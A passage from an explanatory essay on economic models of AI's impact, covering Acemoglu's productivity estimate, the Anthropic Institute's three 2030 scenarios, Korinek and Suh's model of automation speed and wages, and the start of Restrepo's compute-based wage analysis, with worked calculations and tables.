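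In the 2024 draft, which Cunningham summarises, Acemoglu took 20 per cent of US tasks to be exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help substantially with them. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks

On these tasks he assumed an average saving in labour costs of 27 per cent. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, and his result implies that it is about 57 per cent, so the total saving is about 15 per cent:

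0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent of TFP over ten years

The draft's exact figure is 0.71 per cent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early trials covered easy-to-learn tasks with a clear right answer. He lowered the estimate to 0.53 per cent to allow for harder tasks, where success depends on context.

Each factor in the multiplication depends on the state of the technology when it was estimated, as well as on economics. The 20 per cent comes from ratings, published in 2023, of what language models could do. The 27 per cent comes from trials of tools from about the same time. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system, so it may be too low for language models that a firm can rent by the month. The result is a forecast conditional, roughly, on AI remaining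 as good and as costly as it was in 2023.

Recomputing with higher values shows how much this matters. In the table, labour's part of the cost stays at 57 per cent.

| Assumption changed | Tasks exposed | Share of those automated | Labour cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu) | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| More capable AI | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.8% |
| Faster adoption | 20% | 60% | 27% | 1.8% |
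| Larger saving per task | 20% | 23% | 55% | 1.4% |
| All three | 50% | 60% | 55% | 9.4% |

Each change alone raises the gain less than threefold, but together they raise it thirteenfold. Someone who is moderately more optimistic than Acemoglu about each factor will therefore produce a forecast that seems to come from a different school of economics. The last row is approximate because Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes.

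The same arithmetic explains most of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and a much more optimistic one. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that cognitive work was about 60 per cent of the economy, which gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 per cent over ten years. That is 25 times Acemoglu's figure. They count three times as many tasks, they assume that AI reaches all of them instead of 23 per cent (a factor of 4.3), and their gain per task is about twice as large, mainly because they don't scale it down for labour's share of the cost. Together, these differences give a factor of about 26 (3 × 4.3 × 2). The largest is adoption, so the economists disagree more about how widely firms will use AI within ten years than about how useful it is to the people who use it.

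Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence for each factor differently. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, nearly as much in one year as Acemoglu expects in ten. Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund used almost the same three inputs as Acemoglu for Europe but applied them over five years. Their estimate is about 0.2 percentage points a year, three times his rate, partly because the period is shorter.

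Two of the forecasts treat the date more explicitly. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption path taken from earlier technologies. In Cunningham's summary, the gain is 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075, so most of the effect comes after the end of a ten-year forecast. Goldman Sachs's estimate of about 1.5 percentage points a year covers the ten years after widespread adoption, whenever that happens. That decade may not have started, while the decade covered by Acemoglu's 0.07 has, so the two figures may describe different periods.

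Acemoglu's sum also omits new products and any speeding up of research, because it counts only savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines his treatment of each channel and asks why his conclusion is so far from those of other academic economists. The recalculation above suggests that most of the gap can be explained without these omissions. Because his result is for TFP, it also excludes capital accumulation, which is a large part of the next estimate.

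### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of accounting to wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI systems and employs Korinek, and several of the paper's starting values come from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. However, the paper's list of assumptions is unusually complete, so readers can replace any they distrust.

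The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 per cent of US workers, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, feels the effects indirectly. A scenario consists of assumptions about seven things:

- the share of all tasks that AI can affect;
- diffusion, meaning how often people actually use AI when one of those tasks comes up;
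- the productivity gain each time they do;
- how much of this use is automation, where AI does the task alone, and how much is augmentation, where it helps a worker;
- how many new tasks for people appear for each task automated;
- how hard it is for a displaced cognitive worker to find a job in the other group;
- how quickly employers in the other group advertise new jobs.

The last two are the labour-market frictions, which exist because a laid-off software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. By the paper's estimate, a worker's job search outside their own group is normally 17 per cent as effective as a search within it. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4 per cent, on the reasoning that switching groups is harder when many people try at once.

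The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030. The "no-AI path" is an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year without the technology.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion across those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks AI performs (product of the two) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
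| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **GDP above the no-AI path** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **GDP growth over the previous year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour share (60% without AI)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Cognitive wages against the no-AI path** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Other wages against the no-AI path** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
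| **Unemployment (3.8% without AI)** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The TFP calculation is close to Acemoglu's. The substantial scenario multiplies labour's 60 per cent share of the economy by 30 per cent of tasks, 40 per cent diffusion and a gain of 57 per cent (0.45 in logarithms), which gives 0.032, or about 3 per cent. The modest scenario nearly matches his result, with 4 per cent of tasks and a TFP gain of 0.7 per cent, but reaches it by 2030 rather than after a decade.

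GDP rises by more than TFP because automated tasks need computers and buildings. As AI takes over work, the return on capital rises and investors build more, which adds to output. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends 13.8 per cent above the no-AI path. Capital earns about 40 per cent of income, so this adds roughly 0.4 × 13.8 = 5.5 percentage points to the 3.1 from TFP, and slightly higher unemployment brings the total down to 8.3. Nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from investment. In the extreme scenario, GDP is only 21 per cent above the no-AI path if investors respond less to higher returns than Korinek and colleagues assume, and 43 per cent above it if capital is available without limit at today's return. The average wage rises in all three scenarios under their assumption about investment, but falls in the case where investors respond less.

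The labour share falls because, when AI takes over a task completely, the money employers used to pay people for it goes to the owners of the machines, even if the machines are only slightly cheaper. A weaker effect partly offsets this. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so the tasks people still do are hard to replace, and their share of total spending rises. In the extreme scenario the first effect is much larger, and the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent. The economy is also a third larger, and 45 per cent of it is about equal to 60 per cent of the original one, so total labour income hardly changes and almost all the extra output goes to owners of capital.

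As the economy grows richer, demand rises for houses and nursing care as well as for cheap legal drafting, but AI in this model cannot replace the workers who build the houses and provide the care. Pay outside the cognitive occupations therefore ends 34 per cent above the no-AI path. Cognitive workers, by contrast, compete for fewer jobs. Employment in their group is down 21.5 per cent since mid-2026, and 17.9 per cent of them are unemployed.

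The 11.5 per cent fall in cognitive wages depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the level that would give everyone a job closes each year. With fully flexible pay, cognitive wages end 42 per cent below the no-AI path and unemployment is barely higher. With very rigid pay, wages end 2.8 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers have no job. The paper describes the evidence on how fast pay adjusts as unsettled, so the safer conclusion is that cognitive workers lose a great deal in this scenario, through lower pay, unemployment or both.

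### What separates the scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and people used it 10 per cent of the time on those tasks, so it performed about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work. The 10 per cent diffusion figure is a judgement by Korinek and colleagues, who started from the 18 per cent of firms that used AI in late 2025 and chose a lower figure because those firms use AI for few tasks, and only some of the time.

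Only the product of capability and diffusion affects the results. The substantial scenario assumes that AI will be able to affect 30 per cent of tasks by 2030 and that diffusion will be 40 per cent, which gives 12 per cent of tasks. An economist who expects 50 per cent capability and 24 per cent diffusion gets the same 12 per cent. With the other assumptions held equal, the forecasts for GDP, wages and unemployment would be identical, even though they assume sharply different levels of AI capability. They would diverge after 2030, because the economist's forecast leaves far more unused capability to adopt.

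The Census data provide a check on the diffusion factor. To reach its 2030 value, the ratio of AI use to non-use must grow by 26 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 67 per cent in the substantial one and 110 per cent in the extreme one. Among US firms, the ratio grew at about 65 per cent a year between November 2025 and October 2026, very close to the substantial path. This supports the substantial scenario but is not decisive, because the Census ratio is based on firms, while the model's is based on tasks. If firms that already use AI are also using it for more of their work, the ratio for tasks is growing faster than 65 per cent a year.

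Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected productivity to rise 1.4 per cent over three years, which is close to the modest scenario. Executives know their own firms well, and businesses have predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using it six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the autumn figure of 24.6 per cent was slightly higher. But executives know much less about what AI will be able to do in 2029, and they answered the survey before most of this year's progress.

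Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so GDP figures would look quite ordinary for at least another year even if the economy were heading for the extreme path.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also used the public's expectations as inputs. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents also estimated how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The researchers converted each person's answers into values for the model and calculated the economic outcomes they implied. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment themselves.

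The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, which is close to the capability in the extreme scenario, but expected people to use it for only 40 per cent of what it could do. Among the 3,259 people who answered every part, the median implied GDP gain was 8.6 per cent and the median unemployment rate 4.6 per cent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The implied GDP gains for the middle half of respondents ranged from 3 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, gives the typical gain as 10 per cent.

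The 8.6 per cent, and its match with the substantial scenario, depend as much on how the researchers converted the public's answers as on the answers themselves. They treated six tasks out of eight as 71 per cent of all cognitive work. But when they asked workers in cognitive occupations what share of their own hours AI would be able to handle by 2030, the median answer was 27 per cent. Using that figure would cut the capability input from 44 per cent of the economy's tasks to about 17 per cent, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, or the eight well-known tasks may be a poor guide to the rest of a working week.

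Many respondents also seem unfamiliar with present systems. Only 53 per cent thought AI could already write routine business emails as well as a professional, and 24 per cent thought it could build and maintain a working software product. The survey is useful evidence of what Americans believe, which may affect how they vote and train for work, but it adds little to the forecasts of people who follow the technology.

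### Limits of the model

Even the extreme scenario does not reach human-level AI. By 2030, AI in that scenario can affect about 80 per cent of cognitive work and performs nearly half of it, but it does no physical work because the model leaves out advances in robotics. That omission is the main reason Korinek and colleagues do not go beyond 2030. The large rise in wages for electricians and nurses also depends on it. Cheap, capable robots would put those workers in the same position as cognitive workers.

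Faster research adds very little to output, even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas ends only 0.6 per cent above its no-AI level. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP in the model (apart from a trend that AI does not affect), so a 32 per cent larger economy has a 32 per cent larger research budget. But ideas become harder to find as the stock grows, and even a permanent 32 per cent increase in the budget would raise the stock by only about 10 per cent, over decades. New ideas also do not make AI better at automating work in the model. If AI speeds up its own development, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests it has begun to, the model can reflect this only through higher assumptions about capability and gains per task. More than one of the economists who reviewed the draft thought that it might underestimate this effect, and Korinek and colleagues call their own figure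 a likely lower bound.

The model also has no recessions. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. With 12 per cent unemployment, households would probably cut their spending, and more firms would then lay off workers. This objection is sound for the extreme scenario but matters little in the modest one. The model also leaves out demand from spending on data centres, which would raise demand while construction lasted. Some reviewers questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. For example, law firms could hire more people if cheaper legal work led clients to buy much more of it.

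Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the three GDP figures are conditional forecasts and a reader has to supply P(c) to get an unconditional one. Weights of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, chosen purely for illustration, give

0.5 × 1.6% + 0.4 × 8.3% + 0.1 × 32.4% = 7.4%

The extreme scenario contributes 3.2 points of the expected gain, almost as much as the substantial scenario, which is four times as probable. Moving another ten percentage points of probability from the modest scenario to the extreme one raises the expected gain to 10.4 per cent without any change in the economic assumptions.

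## How the speed of automation affects wages

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 30 per cent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and the average wage is 9.7 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages if automation continues until machines can perform every task. In their model, wages depend on a race between automation, which leaves people with fewer tasks, and capital accumulation, which gives them more machines to work with. A wave of automation that would raise wages if it spread over decades can lower them if it comes within a few years.

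### Tasks and the frontier

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks that never change. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and marking problem sets. They assume that new jobs only combine old tasks in new ways. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, types it, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things before generative AI. The assumption is a strong one, because many economists expect new tasks to make up for some of those lost to automation. If it is right, new jobs offer workers no lasting protection, because a machine that can do every task in a job can probably do the job.

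The model ranks these tasks by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. This ranking often differs from how difficult people find the tasks. A computer can add two numbers in a single operation, but it needs a great many to make a robot walk over rough ground. Machines can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do those above it. This frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has.

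The long-run outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, as the finite size of the brain suggests, the frontier eventually passes that maximum and all tasks are automated. If they don't, or if law and custom reserve some tasks for people, machines keep taking over tasks but never take over all of them. Korinek and Suh model this case with a Pareto distribution of tasks, for which the human share of tasks shrinks by the same percentage every year.

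The yearly percentage fall in the human share of tasks is the product of how fast the frontier rises and how quickly tasks thin out at higher levels of complexity. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimates that the computing power behind leading AI systems grows about tenfold a year once better algorithms are counted. If the frontier rose at that rate and the human share shrank by 1 per cent a year, each tenfold increase in computing would bring only 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks within reach of automation. Fast progress in computing is therefore compatible with slow automation. The March 2024 text of Korinek and Suh's paper makes rising wages depend on a thick enough tail of complex tasks, while the abstract published by the National Bureau of Economic Research makes them depend on slow enough automation, which is the same condition in the model.

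### When labour stops being scarce

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 300 machines and 100 equally important tasks, and a machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do. Output depends on every task, so firms spread their workers and machines evenly. If machines can do 60 of the tasks, each of those gets 5 machines, while each of the 40 human tasks gets 2.5 workers. Workers are scarcer than machines, so a firm would pay more for another worker than for another machine.

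If machines can do 80 of the tasks and all the workers stay on the other 20, each of those 20 has 5 workers, while each of the 80 has only 3.75 machines. Firms gain by moving 20 workers into tasks that machines can also do, which gives every task 4 workers or machines. An extra worker then adds as much as an extra machine, and competition pushes the wage down to the return on a machine.

In general, with K units of capital, L workers and a share φ of tasks that machines can do, labour is scarce as long as an automated task gets more capital than a human task gets labour:

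K/φ > L/(1 − φ), which rearranges to φ < (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

With three machines per worker, the threshold is 75 per cent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how steeply wages fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of just 0.2, wages climb until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks. They then drop by about 85 per cent as the automated share goes from 83 to 91 per cent, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted further rises.

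For their simulations, they set the elasticity at 0.5, labour at 1, capital at 4.6 and the automated share at 60.8 per cent, which gives workers 66 per cent of income, roughly as now. With that elasticity, output and the wage are

Y = A / [φ²/K + (1 − φ)²/L]

w = (1 − φ)² Y² / (A L²)

where A, the general level of productivity, is 0.5. The table applies these formulas to two extreme cases. In one, automation comes so fast that nobody has time to invest, and capital stays at 4.6. In the other, investors add capital at once whenever its yearly return rises above 14 per cent, which is just enough to cover wear and tear (10 per cent) and people's impatience (4 per cent).

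| Tasks machines can do | Output, capital fixed | Wage, capital fixed | Wage, capital adjusts at once | Capital this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 2.20 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 4.16 | 22 |
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | unlimited |

Korinek and Suh prove that if households save optimally, the wage always lies between these two cases. At 80 per cent automation, it could be less than half of its starting level or about three times as high, depending only on how much investors have built by then.

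Automation pushes wages up by letting plentiful capital do more of the work, which raises output, and pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, where each extra worker adds less. With capital fixed at 4.6, the wage peaks when machines do about 58 per cent of tasks. The simulated economy starts just past that point, so further automation lowers wages unless investment adds enough capital to offset the effect.

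To keep labour scarce, an economy needs more than 4 units of capital per worker at 80 per cent automation, 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent (the bottom row), no amount of investment can keep labour scarce. The step from nearly full to full automation can therefore affect wages more than all the automation before it.

### The long-run race

Over long periods, the result depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks compared with how fast capital can grow. The formulas above show why. Call the yearly percentage fall in the human share n. Since the wage depends on the square of (1 − φ)Y,

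wage growth = 2 × (output growth − n)

Output growth depends on how fast the two terms in the denominator of Y shrink. The labour term, (1 − φ)²/L, shrinks at 2n a year. Once machines do nearly everything, the capital term, φ²/K, shrinks at the rate at which capital grows. The term that shrinks more slowly limits output growth, so output grows at 2n or at the growth rate of capital, whichever is lower.

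Capital growth has a ceiling. When machines do almost everything, an extra unit of capital yields A, or 50 per cent a year, which leaves 40 per cent after depreciation. The saver's rule from the discussion of interest rates, r = ρ + θg, then gives the growth that households will choose. With impatience ρ at 4 per cent and θ (risk aversion, in the paper) at 2,

g = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18, or 18 per cent a year

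As long as n, the rate at which the human share shrinks, is below 9 per cent a year, capital can keep pace with automation. Output grows at 2n, and wages grow at 2 × (2n − n), which is also 2n. If n is 1 per cent, wages rise by 2 per cent a year, close to the rate in rich countries over the past century. When n is between 9 and 18 per cent, capital falls behind. Output grows at 18 per cent regardless of n, so wages grow at 2 × (18 − n) per cent, and each additional point of n lowers wage growth by two points. Above 18 per cent, the economy crosses the threshold, and the wage falls to 0.5 and stays there.

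| Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | tends to 0 |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | tends to 0 |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | tends to 0 |
| 20% | 18% | none, after a fall to 0.5 | tends to 0 |

In the range between 9 and 18 per cent, workers would get richer every year, but labour's share of national income would tend to zero. The proof in the paper's appendix gives this result, which must hold when output grows faster than wages and the number of workers stays the same. The main text mistakenly gives the limit as one.

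The figures of 9 and 18 per cent depend heavily on A and on saving, so they are much less robust than the pattern of rising, then falling, then zero wage growth. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, capital could grow by only 8 per cent a year, and the limits would be 4 and 8 per cent. The 18 per cent ceiling also requires households to save 56 per cent of output in the long run. If they saved 30 per cent, capital could grow by at most 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 5 per cent a year, and wages would collapse whenever the human share shrank faster than that. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, which is closer to what rich countries save today, capital would not grow at all in the long run, and wages would eventually collapse under steady automation at any speed.

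Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios give a rough idea of how fast automation might proceed over the next few years. Allowing for new tasks, they assume that the human share of work shrinks between mid-2026 and 2030 by about 0.2 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 1.8 per cent in the substantial one and 8.6 per cent in the extreme one. In the last year of the extreme scenario, it shrinks by about 15 per cent. If that pace continued, it would be in the range where, on Korinek and Suh's parameters, faster automation lowers wage growth. With a saving rate of 30 per cent, it would cause wages to collapse.

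Investment matters just as much in the later model. When Korinek and colleagues varied how strongly investors respond to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario ranged from 9 per cent below its level without AI to 30 per cent above it. Labour income can fall even without very capable AI. When they combined the substantial scenario's AI with a weak investment response and the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job switching, GDP rose by 7.2 per cent, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP.

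### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures from the same starting point. Their 5- and 20-year timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2023 that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Simulation | Human share of tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year, never reaches zero | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Falls in a straight line to zero | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
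| Full automation in 5 years | Falls in a straight line to zero | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation, then a long tail | Falls fast, then slowly, never reaches zero | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The economy reaches the same end state whether full automation takes 5 years or 20. In both cases, the wage finishes at 0.5, 64 per cent below its starting level, and output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year. Faster automation brings the wage loss forward and leaves less time to invest. If capital stayed at 4.6, the economy would cross the threshold after 2.7 years on the fast path and 10.9 years on the slow one. In the simulations, which include investment, the collapse comes after about 3 years on the fast path, while on the slow path the labour share starts to fall rapidly only after about year 14.

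Business as usual differs from both of these in its speed and its end state, so comparing them does not show which difference causes the collapse. A cleaner test would compare two economies that automate at the same speed early on but end up in different places. On the 20-year path, the human share starts by shrinking at 5 per cent a year. If the share shrank by 5 per cent a year for ever, the formula above implies that wages would eventually grow by 10 per cent a year. After five years, people would still do 78 per cent of their original tasks in that economy and 75 per cent on the path to full automation. Economists could hardly distinguish the two using statistics on automation, yet wages would rise rapidly in one and collapse in the other. Early data on the pace of automation are therefore of little use for predicting where wages will end up, unless economists also know whether some human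 tasks will remain.

Speed alone makes wages collapse in the burst scenario. People keep some tasks for ever, as they do under business as usual, but machines take over many tasks before investors can build enough capital. Wages recover as capital catches up. If the burst leaves people with 10 per cent of tasks (an illustrative figure), labour becomes scarce again once there are more than 9 units of capital per worker. Starting from 4.6 units, this takes just under four years if capital grows by 18 per cent a year, but more than 13 years if it grows by 5 per cent. With the slower growth, many people, including a worker who loses her salary at 55, could reach the end of their careers before wages recover.

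All four simulations assume that capital can switch from one task to another at once. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in an extension where newly automatable tasks need their own equipment, such as AI chips. When AI first becomes able to do these tasks, wages don't move, because the equipment doesn't exist yet. Wages then fall as investors build it and displaced workers crowd into the remaining human tasks. Once the new equipment has replaced people in all the affected tasks, wages start to rise again. Wages can therefore stay steady for a time after very capable models arrive, and this is not evidence that the models will have no effect.

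### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has a single household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When automation reaches the threshold with capital still at 4.6, the wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50 but total output rises from 2.14 to 2.80, which makes the household 31 per cent richer. A worker with no savings would be 64 per cent poorer. The model can therefore be used to forecast wages, but forecasting living standards also requires knowing who owns the capital.

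The simulated household also knows exactly when full automation will come and invests in advance, whereas real investors have to choose among forecasts that differ by decades. If full automation surprised them, they would have built less capital beforehand, and wages would collapse sooner than in the simulations. If they expected it earlier than it came, workers would benefit from the extra capital for longer.

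Everyone in the model also has a job at all times, because wages fall as far as necessary to keep people employed. In practice, a fast decline in demand for workers causes some unemployment as well as lower wages. Korinek and colleagues' later model suggests roughly how fast demand can fall before employers have to lay people off. About 0.63 per cent of workers in cognitive occupations leave their jobs each month in normal times, so employers can handle a decline of up to about 7 per cent a year by not replacing them. A faster decline forces layoffs. Even a slower one can raise unemployment, because the people who leave may have to look for work in unfamiliar occupations.

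Korinek and Suh relax the assumption of identical workers in an extension where each person can do tasks up to some level of complexity. Once the automation frontier passes that level, the person competes directly with machines and earns what a machine earns. In the earlier table's case where machines can do 70 per cent of tasks and capital is still 4.6, each worker earns 1.17 if all are identical. If 30 per cent of them can't do anything beyond the frontier, those workers earn 0.20 each and the others earn 1.76. The average wage can therefore stay high while wages collapse for almost a third of the workforce. If task complexity has no upper limit but most people's skills do, a shrinking group of very skilled workers earns more and more. People with expensive training lose most when the frontier passes them, because their wages were higher to begin with.

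In all of these versions, the frontier rises at a rate that doesn't depend on wages. The blogger lydianottingham objects in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high wages are a reason to automate, so companies will spend more on automating whatever remains expensive, even if human tasks have no maximum complexity. This is a good objection, and it makes the business-as-usual path less secure than it looks. If wages double every 35 years while the return on a machine stays about the same, the gain from replacing a worker grows, and a human share that has been shrinking by 1 per cent a year may start to shrink faster.

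Low wages remove the incentive to automate. Beyond the threshold, a worker costs no more than a machine, so a firm would gain nothing by automating another task and would not pay for the research. Automation would pause until investment made labour scarce again. If profit guides automation, the economy might therefore stay near the threshold for long periods, with wages neither soaring nor settling permanently at the floor. The exception is a general-purpose AI that can do the remaining tasks without extra research, because firms would already have the capability, however low wages were.

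Another simplification is that machines never get better at a task after they first learn to do it, so the gains from automation come only from replacing expensive labour with cheap capital. AI that did a task far better than people would raise output more, which would help workers whose tasks had not been automated. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce land or minerals worsen the outlook for wages, while automated research could make wages rise again even after a collapse.

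### Slowing automation down

If wages can collapse because automation is too fast, a government might protect them by slowing it down. Korinek and Suh calculate the constant pace of automation that gives the fastest long-run wage growth. With their parameters, the human share of tasks shrinks by 9 per cent a year at that pace, and wages grow by 18 per cent a year.

In the simulation with full automation in 20 years, this rule requires no government action for about the first 14 years, because the technology cannot yet bring the human share down to where it would be if it had shrunk by 9 per cent a year from the start. After that, the technology would allow a smaller human share than the rule does, so the government holds automation back. Wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing.

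The restrained economy loses little output at first, but the loss keeps growing and eventually amounts to almost all of what it could have produced. Growth in both economies approaches 18 per cent a year, but it rises more slowly in the restrained one, so the gap in output keeps widening.

This result supports a general slowdown less than it may seem to. The best pace for wages is nine times the business-as-usual pace, and below that best pace, slower automation means slower wage growth. The best pace also depends on how much households save. If they saved 30 per cent of output, it would be 2.5 per cent a year, and a government that aimed for 9 per cent would cause the collapse it wanted to prevent. Since nobody knows the best pace, a government would do better to watch whether wages are keeping up with investment than to set a target for automation in advance.

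The policy would also become harder to enforce. After ten years of 18 per cent growth, wages would be more than five times as high, while the machines that could replace the workers would cost about the same as before. Every employer would have a growing incentive to break the rule. The government would have to enforce it forever, because wages would collapse soon after enforcement stopped.

Reserving certain jobs for people might be easier than controlling the overall pace of automation. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society might keep human even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. But people may not want to keep them human for ever. If AI judges proved much fairer and more consistent than human ones, defendants would have a strong case for demanding them. Robot priests might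 also become so humanlike that few in their congregations could tell the difference.

Slowing automation also makes people worse off by the model's own standard. The model has a single household, which receives all the income from the machines, so it gains nothing by giving up output to protect its wages. The policy makes sense only if people who live on wages own little of the capital and don't receive a share of the returns in some other way.

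## Growth and wages once machines can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines long-run growth and pay in an economy where AI can already do every kind of work, so its arrival date is no longer in question. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, concludes that people would still earn wages, but that pay would no longer keep up with economic growth. Nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of computers.

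### A worker's value in computing power

In this model, human-level AI is a set of recipes for turning computing power into work, including physical work that computers do through robots. Every kind of work takes a finite amount of computing, though the amount may be very large. An AI therapist good enough to make up for the missing human touch, for example, might need so much computing that nobody would run it. But the supply of computing keeps growing.

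Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the supply of that work also grows or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy and food, delivering goods and doing science probably qualify. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the supply of that work stays fixed and its price remains within bounds. His examples include crafts, hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics.

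Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people repaired power lines, everything else would expand with computing power while the number of repairs stayed the same, until repairs became so valuable that they were worth using computing for. Comparative advantage, the theory that two countries gain if each makes what it is relatively best at, doesn't reserve any kind of bottleneck work for people alone, because it doesn't require both countries to specialise completely. A small country can't supply everything a very large trading partner needs, so the large one makes both goods.

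Before this point, computers and people depend on each other, so more computers can make workers scarcer and raise their pay. Afterwards, each can replace the other and their contributions simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, output is

Y = A × (Q + cL)

where Q is computing power, L is the number of workers, c is the computing needed to replace one worker, and A is the output that a unit of computing adds. Hiring one more person is worth exactly as much as c more units of computing, so competition sets the wage at A × c.

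Take an economy of 100 workers in which a unit of computing adds £10,000 a year and replacing a worker takes four units.

| Units of computing | Output | Wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | £8m | £40,000 | £4m | 50% |
| 3,600 | £40m | £40,000 | £4m | 10% |
| 39,600 | £400m | £40,000 | £4m | 1% |

Output rises fiftyfold and nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut, but labour's share of income tends to zero. All the growth comes from adding computers, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power.

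If workers have different skills, each earns the value of the computing needed to replace them in the most computationally demanding work they can do. At the same £10,000 a unit, a bookkeeper who could be replaced by one unit would earn £10,000, and a plumber who could be replaced by six would earn £60,000. Tasks that people find easy can need a lot of computing, so pay might have little to do with years of training.

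People can keep doing supplementary work, but their pay for it won't rise indefinitely. Suppose audiences pay a singer £35,000 and replacing her would take £60,000 of computing. Nobody will automate her job at that pay, but somebody would if it rose above £60,000.

The labour share might not fall at once. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers in 2023 and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, the world's eight billion people would supply at least 80,000 times as much computing as its computers, and labour would at first receive nearly all income. With computing power tripling every year, computers would take 10 to 14 years to match that. This probably overstates the wait, because machines can do many jobs with far less computing than a brain uses. If human-level AI arrives in 2045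 rather than 2027, there will be far more computers to run it, so labour's share would fall much faster.

### Why wages could go either way

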